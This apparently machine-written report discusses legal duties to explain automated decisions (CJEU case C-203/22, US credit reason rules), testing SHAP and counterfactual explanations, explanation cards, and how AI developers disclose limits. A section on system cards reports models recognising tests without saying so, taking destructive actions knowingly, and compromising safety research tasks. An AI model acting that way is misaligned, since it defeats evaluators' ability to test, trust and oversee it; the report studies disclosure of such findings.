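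The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to give the customer meaningful information. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

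The CJEU held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The word "actually" matters because a clear explanation of her credit score would not have told her why she was refused. Her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). BEUC quotes the judges' requirement that the company explain how it obtained the result of the "actual" profiling.

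NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* points out that the CJEU treats the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision in itself. A developer that only supplies scores may therefore owe explanations to people who have never been its customers. In one case, a phone company refused someone a contract, but the duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet, which had supplied the credit score.

Giving a customer the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) suggested telling the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. The company could still choose whichever counterfactual suits it best.

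An expert in the case wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose more, including how it turned personal data into a score and which values it had assigned to the customer. The expert also asked for a list of other people scored under the same rules, according to NYU. Such a list would help show whether the company used the rules it described, since an invented rule would probably give the wrong scores for some of those people.

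A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule that removes the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved. The court or authority can also compare the explanation with the company's own records, which the customer can't do.

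### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The regulation that Chung and colleagues quote requires the reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", and telling an applicant that her credit score was too low is not enough.

The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with her ability to repay. In this report's terms, American lenders must give the faithful reason even when it isn't plausible. The bank that refused an applicant because of her postcode and the fact that she applied at two in the morning would have to give her both reasons.

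The commentary also explains how to choose reasons when a lender uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two comparisons give different main reasons:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
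|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 15 |
| Savings | 15 | 35 | 20 | 38 | 23 |
| Time in job | 30 | 32 | 2 | 33 | 3 |

One comparison lists debts first and the other lists savings first, and the lender may use either. Both lists describe the scorecard accurately, because the applicant's total is the sum of the points for each factor. A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs a method such as SHAP to divide up the score, and has to check whether the result describes the model accurately.

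The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. A 2023 circular added that lenders can't pick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the status of both circulars before relying on them. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

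Outside credit law, the most general American rule is the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and even a literally true statement can be deceptive. The ban doesn't require a company to explain its model, but a company that advertises a reasoning summary as "everything the model considered" is making a factual claim that consumers may rely on.

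### A letter with the wrong reasons

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a woman a loan, and the bank uses SHAP to choose the reasons it gives in her refusal letter. The letter lists a short time in her job and high debts. The bank's engineers then run the model on a copy of her application that shows ten years in the job and no debts, and it still refuses the loan. It approves the loan only when they also remove three recent applications for credit elsewhere.

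The letter is specific and easy to understand, but it leaves out her recent applications, which were enough to get her refused. In the United States, they are probably a principal reason, so the letter probably breaks the credit rule. In the EU, if the decision was fully automated, the letter doesn't describe the procedure actually applied. If a loan officer made the final decision, she may have to rely on Article 86 and argue that the recent applications were a main element.

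The bank may have bought the system from a supplier whose instructions described the SHAP output as the reasons for each decision. Once Article 13 applies to the system, those instructions would not meet its requirement that instructions be correct. The bank should therefore ask the supplier how it tested the explanations.

The woman is unlikely to complain, because the reasons look sensible. The bank can catch many such errors before it sends its letters by changing all the listed factors to favourable values and running the model again. It has to change them together, because two factors may each be enough for a refusal. If the model still refuses her, the letter is missing a reason. To find reasons that don't belong, the bank can repeat the test, leaving a different listed factor unchanged each time. If the model approves her anyway, that factor was not needed to explain the refusal. The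 changed applications have to remain realistic, since a model may behave differently on applications that no real person could submit.

### Do these duties reward plausible explanations?

Chung and colleagues argue that legal duties to explain could turn AI governance into a "box-ticking" exercise that creates a false sense of security. They expect that companies will spend heavily on explainable models even where these don't improve accuracy or safety.

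Banks' incentives support this worry. Applicants can tell whether a rejection letter is clear, but not whether it gives the true reasons. Few will object to a letter that cites a short time in their job, but one that cites the hour they applied will bring complaints and perhaps a lawsuit. An inspector who checks only that every letter contains specific reasons will approve both. A bank that switches to a more faithful method of explanation may therefore gain nothing and end up sending stranger letters.

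BEUC wants stronger rights to explanation, but it has a similar concern about Article 86. It warns that the right could become "a purely formal obligation" without clear guidelines.

However, most of these laws do require explanations to be truthful. The American commentary even requires lenders to disclose reasons that will puzzle the applicant. Chung and colleagues themselves accept that the credit rule sets a usable standard, because it rules out models whose main factors the lender can't isolate. But they call it effective and practicable only because it applies to a narrow field. Their paper also predates the CJEU's judgment and relies partly on a proposed EU directive on AI liability that the European Commission has since withdrawn.

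The problem is therefore mainly enforcement. Somebody has to compare the explanations with the model, and normally only the company, a court or a regulator can do so. An examiner with access to the model can test for discrimination without the bank's explanations, as Bordt and colleagues argued, but still has to check them to find out whether the bank gave its applicants the real reasons.

The objection is most convincing for Article 86, which requires explanations to be clear but doesn't expressly require them to be correct. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. These changes would get explanations to more people but wouldn't make the explanations more accurate. Guidelines could also require deployers to test a random sample of their explanations against the model and keep the results for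 the regulator.

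## Writing the statement of limits

A bank that has run all these checks has many results, such as its surrogate's fidelity for each group, the spread of SHAP values over repeated runs, and the range of balances for which its advice holds. The bank has to write a short statement that gives a refused applicant the two or three results she needs, in sentences she can act on, and a full statement for the record, because an auditor needs all of them.

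### What to include

A full statement of limits has eight parts:

1. the claim, with the model version, inputs and people it covers;
2. the method and its settings;
3. how the developer chose the examples, and out of how many;
4. the error, or the share of the model's behaviour that the explanation doesn't account for;
5. the result of the same test on a null model;
6. known failures, and where they occur;
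7. conclusions that readers must not draw;
8. what would change the developer's assessment.

Most of the statement comes from the developer's records, and several parts match the reporting steps in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The seventh part has to come from tests on readers, because developers are bad at predicting what readers will wrongly conclude. The eighth part is a commitment. A developer who writes "we will withdraw this explanation if fidelity in any group falls below 90%" can't quietly lower the threshold to 85% later.

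A good statement can be short and still show readers which parts of a conclusion depend on the company's word. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarised its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in a few paragraphs. It dates its observations to 23 September and says it had access to the interface that outside programmers use, plus some information from Anthropic. Its main conclusion is that the model is much better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable results. It bases this primarily on one coding task and on what Anthropic shared in a questionnaire and an interview. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and it refers readers to a later report that draws on much more internal information.

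### Model cards, saliency cards and explanation cards

Developers already have several standard formats for disclosing limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. *Saliency Cards* (2022), by Boggust and colleagues, adapts the idea to saliency maps. Each card describes a method by ten attributes in three groups, covering how the method works, how it responds to changes in the model or data, and how people perceive the result. One attribute is whether the map changes when the method explains a different label, and Rudin's husky map failed on this one. Explanation cards, by Günther and colleagues, each accompany a single explanation.

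| Format | What it describes | Main reader | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model | Someone deciding whether to use the model | Whether explanations of the model are sound |
| Saliency card | One explanation method | Someone choosing a method | Whether the method works on a particular case |
| Explanation card | One explanation of one output | The person who receives it | How well the model performs overall |

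A bank may need all three kinds of document, but only the last is any use to a refused applicant.

None of the formats specifies when to give no explanation. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, comes closer with its four principles for explainable AI. Together, three of them require a system to give reasons that its users can understand and that correctly reflect how it produced the output. The fourth, "knowledge limits", requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a loan-scoring model built for salaried employees should refer a self-employed applicant to a loan officer instead of scoring her. The principle is about outputs, but it makes equal sense for explanations. Software that can't produce a sound explanation should give none and state the reason.

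### The card for a refused loan

Günther and colleagues' card for a loan applicant has four paragraphs and about 140 words. The model is the decision tree they trained on German credit data. It sorts applicants into groups and gives everyone in a group the same answer.

The first paragraph gives the decision and the counterfactual, stating that the system refused the applicant because she has no savings and that she should open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. An ordinary letter would end here. But "because" is too strong, since the software found one change that would reverse the decision and there may be others. The researchers typically asked it for only one, and the card doesn't include the number of alternatives or the rule for choosing among them.

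According to the second paragraph, the advice is valid as long as her savings are above 100 marks and she doesn't open a checking account. These limits are the borders of the compartment she would move into, so the bank can read them off the tree. Beyond them, she might still be approved, but she has no guarantee. The paragraph also states that her housing and other credits don't influence the prediction. The bank has established this only within the borders, and the tree may well use housing elsewhere, so "Your housing won't affect this advice" would be safer.

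The third paragraph is a caveat that changes in other features, such as her job or her number of dependants, may alter the decision. The fourth describes similar applicants. Those younger than 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

Now suppose she is 26 and needs a year to save the money. The age in the fourth paragraph suggests that the tree may treat people differently after 26.5, but the second paragraph doesn't mention age, and the list in the third ends with "etc." She can't tell whether the advice will still apply after her next birthday. Günther and colleagues limited the safe ranges to features that a person might change, which may be why age is missing. But she will get older while she saves, so a real card should cover age.

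Even so, the card is much better than a bare counterfactual. In a second example, for a model that predicts income, the card advises someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. According to the card, this advice holds only if her education doesn't go beyond a master's. Without this limit, most people would assume that a doctorate would do at least as well.

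### The card for a doctor

The doctor's card accompanies SHAP values from a model that predicts heart disease. It begins with the model's classification of the patient as sick, based on a score of 0.565, where any positive score means sick. A hurried doctor could read the score as a 56.5% chance of disease. But it is the raw output of a boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Such raw outputs are usually log-odds, where 0 is an even chance. If so, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.565), or about 64%. The card should give the probability instead of the score.

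Next, the card defines the region its plots cover, using the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. The region contains men aged 29 to 62, with resting blood pressure from 112 to 160 and cholesterol from 157 to 325, among other limits. A doctor who reads "similar patients" will probably picture a much narrower group.

The rest of the card has a plot for each feature. In the plot for age, a red dot marks the patient's SHAP value, blue dots mark his neighbours' values, and a blue line shows the trend. Two dotted lines form an error band. To draw them, the software takes each patient in the region, changes only his age to v, and calculates

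his SHAP value for age + f(v, rest of his record) − f(his real record)

This gives one curve per patient, which starts at his dot and follows the change in the model's prediction. The dotted lines trace the highest and lowest curves at each age. If the model is additive, all the curves coincide and the band has no width.

The small two-feature model, which outputs 1 when the features differ and 0 when they match, shows the opposite extreme. The SHAP values for feature 1 are all −0.25 or +0.25, and the trend line is flat at zero. At (0,0), the SHAP value is −0.25, and changing feature 1 to 1 raises the output by 1, so the curve reaches 0.75. At (0,1), the SHAP value is +0.25, and the same change lowers the output by 1, so the curve reaches −0.75. The band is therefore 1.5 wide, although the dots are only 0.5 apart. It shows that feature 1 can have a large effect in either direction, which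 the flat line hides.

Günther and colleagues advise against relating the plot to the model's predictions if the band is too large, but they give no cutoff. A sensible cutoff depends on the doctor's question. Suppose the patient is 43, his dot is at −0.22, and the doctor wants to know whether the model would give him a higher score at 53. If the dotted lines at 53 are at −0.10 and +0.15, both are above −0.22, so his score would be 0.12 to 0.37 higher. If they are at −0.60 and +0.50, his score could be higher or lower, and the doctor should ignore the plot. The software could apply this rule and omit the plot in such cases.

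The developer could answer a question about this patient alone by running the model with his age changed and printing the result. The band is useful for claims about patients like him, but it comes from only about 50 people. Another patient from the same group would have roughly a 4% chance (2 in 51) of having a curve that fell outside the band at a given age.

A card can also state how much the SHAP values vary within the region, but these tolerances add up across features. Suppose a model uses ten features and scores a patient 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each SHAP value is stable to within 0.05, the scores of similar patients can differ from his by up to 0.5, so none is below 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.1, the scores can differ by up to 1, so a similar patient could have any score on the scale.

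In Günther and colleagues' examples, plots from the same boosted model showed a narrow band for age for one patient and a very wide one for another. A general warning about the model would have been too strong for the first patient and too mild for the second.

### Who has to find the limits

Without a card, it is up to the reader to know what a counterfactual or a SHAP value means, and to notice when it doesn't support her conclusion. Günther and colleagues want to move this responsibility to the provider, who can run the model. If a bank promises that its advice holds for any balance above $14,000 and then refuses someone with $16,000, the mistake is plainly the bank's. If the bank had given only a counterfactual, it could reply that its explanation was correct for exactly $14,000.

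The extra work is manageable, because software can fill in text templates with the computed values. But each method and use needs its own card, and the SHAP card is still quite technical. Günther and colleagues hope someone will develop simpler ones.

A dishonest bank could also invent the ranges. An auditor who can run the model can check a stated range by testing 300 random points within it. If the model approves all of them, she can be 95% confident that it refuses less than 1% of the range.

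Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so it is unknown whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. The case for the cards currently depends on proofs about the information they contain.

### What AI companies disclose

Large AI developers publish system cards, which are long reports on how they tested a model and what they found. Anthropic has admitted that it had no viable dedicated test for the reliability of Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a decline in how much Astra's reasoning reveals. Google gives no error rate for its thought summaries.

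In a June 2026 summary, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 often recognises tests and reasons about being graded, and that this is "not always verbalized". A reader can conclude that if the model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is weak evidence that it didn't recognise one. Anthropic also wrote that "interpretability analyses indicate" the model is aware that some of its destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. That sentence includes no method, number of cases or comparison with chance, so someone who reads only the summary can't judge how strong the evidence is.

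The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of the model's awareness of being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

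This is far more specific, but cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. That could matter a lot. If a model misbehaves in 2% of tests, but behaves perfectly in 43% of them only because it has noticed the test, then it misbehaves in 2/0.57, or 3.5%, of the rest. The 43% would also be easier to interpret if the card reported the score the judge gives when the internal evidence comes from a different transcript.

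Another gap is what would change the company's assessment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a biology exercise from the same card. Graders estimated the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed its next risk threshold, and Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have. Unless Anthropic names that number in advance, readers can't tell whether it would have judged any result to be below the threshold.

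Outside reviewers have found that important limits can be hard to notice even when a system card includes them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's reporting with OpenAI's and Google's. British government testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the card reported this result under a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, a problem it found to be common in the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than the other two companies about how its models compare with competitors' and about test answers leaking into training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details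 about the leaks. Simula reviewed reporting in general, so its findings don't show which company is most open about explanations.

Research papers sometimes disclose limits better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say in their introduction, before showing any descriptions, that training doesn't explicitly reward natural language autoencoders for faithful descriptions, and that they confirmed their case studies by independent methods.

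### Whether warnings change what readers do

General warnings may do very little. Lakkaraju and Bastani warned every law student in their experiment, but most of the students they misled still trusted the model. With no unwarned group for comparison, the experiment can't rule out that the warning had a small effect.

The exact wording of a statement of limits may matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, and some of these people saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from people over-relying less on wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.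 The difference between the two wordings could itself be due to chance, so the study doesn't prove that the first is better.

Raees and Papangelis, however, found that displaying an AI's uncertainty generally had no effect on appropriate reliance. To be effective, such warnings probably have to vary from answer to answer. If a system attaches "I'm not sure" to every answer, readers can only become more suspicious of all of them, including the correct ones.

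These experiments tested statements of doubt about an answer, not about an explanation. The closest evidence on explanations is Xuan and colleagues' finding that people recognise what they can conclude from an explanation more easily than what they can't. This is a reason to spell out the conclusion readers should not draw, as in "this does not mean that savings matter most", instead of writing "interpret with caution". A developer can test such a sentence by showing it to a random half of readers.

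### Two statements rewritten

A bank might write to the applicant with $4,000 in her account:

> Our system considered many factors, including your savings. This explanation is a simplified approximation and may not reflect every aspect of the decision.

Nothing that happens to her could prove this false, and she can't act on it. A specific version, with invented figures, might be:

> Our model refused your application on 3 November. It would have approved the same application with $14,000 in your account. In our tests, this advice worked for balances from $14,000 to $60,000, as long as your income is between $50,000 and $70,000, you are no older than 35 and nothing else changes. We have not tested it outside these limits. When we checked 300 letters like this one, the advice was wrong in 4. We found nine changes that would have reversed the decision, and you can ask us for the other eight.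 We always send the one that alters the fewest details, so this advice does not mean that savings matter most to the model. We will replace the model next June. If you apply after that, this advice will need checking again first, and you can ask us to do that.

She is 32, earns $55,000, and plans to save the money over two years. Her age and income will be within the limits then, but the model will no longer be in use, so the last paragraph is the most important one for her. The letter doesn't need a null model, because the bank confirmed the advice by running the real model on the changed application. The settings and the tie-break can go in the technical record.

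The second vague statement is about a model's internals:

> Our interpretability tools show that the model did not suspect it was being tested.

A specific version, again with invented figures, might be:

> We used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activity of version 3.1 in 200 test conversations, drawn at random from 5,000. In each one, we read the descriptions of 20 tokens we had chosen beforehand. The descriptions mentioned a test in 30 conversations (15%, give or take 5 points). In 200 ordinary conversations, they did in 4 (2%). Training does not reward this tool for being truthful, and about half of the names and details it gave were wrong when we checked them against the conversations. We also took 10 of the 30 conversations at random and removed the signs of a test. The mentions disappeared in 7, and the model's behaviour changed in 2. The model may have suspected a test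 in some of the other 170 conversations. We will revise this statement if a second method finds suspicion in more than a quarter of the tests.

The vague version presented a lack of evidence in most conversations as proof about all of them. The "2 out of 10" is the kind of figure that cheema wants from Anthropic. But with only ten conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the developer should test more before relying on the figure.

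### Unread, self-protective or too revealing

Many people won't read statements like these, so a developer should put the most important limit right next to the claim it qualifies and move the rest to the record. Sometimes the developer can avoid the need for a caveat. If a plot's error band is too wide, for example, leaving out the plot is safer than printing it with a warning that the doctor may skip.

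Critics may also suspect that caveats mainly protect the company. Vague ones do, because "may not reflect every aspect" protects the bank whatever goes wrong. A specific statement exposes the bank, because it could be proved false by one applicant who has $20,000, with nothing else changed, and is refused. The bank's lawyers may prefer the vague version for that reason. But even specific disclosures can protect a company if they are hard to find, like the result Simula found beneath a reassuring headline. The limits that would most change a reader's mind should therefore come first.

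The last worry is that people will use the details to game the system. An applicant who knows that she needs $14,000 could borrow $10,000 from a friend for a week. But she could already get that idea from the counterfactual, so disclosing the limits adds little risk, and the bank can protect itself by checking her average balance over six months. The risk is greater in fraud detection, where a list of safe ranges would help criminals, and in tests of AI models, where published details could end up in the training data of later models. In such cases, the developer can give the full statement to an independent auditor and publish a shorter one that names the auditor and describes what it leaves out.
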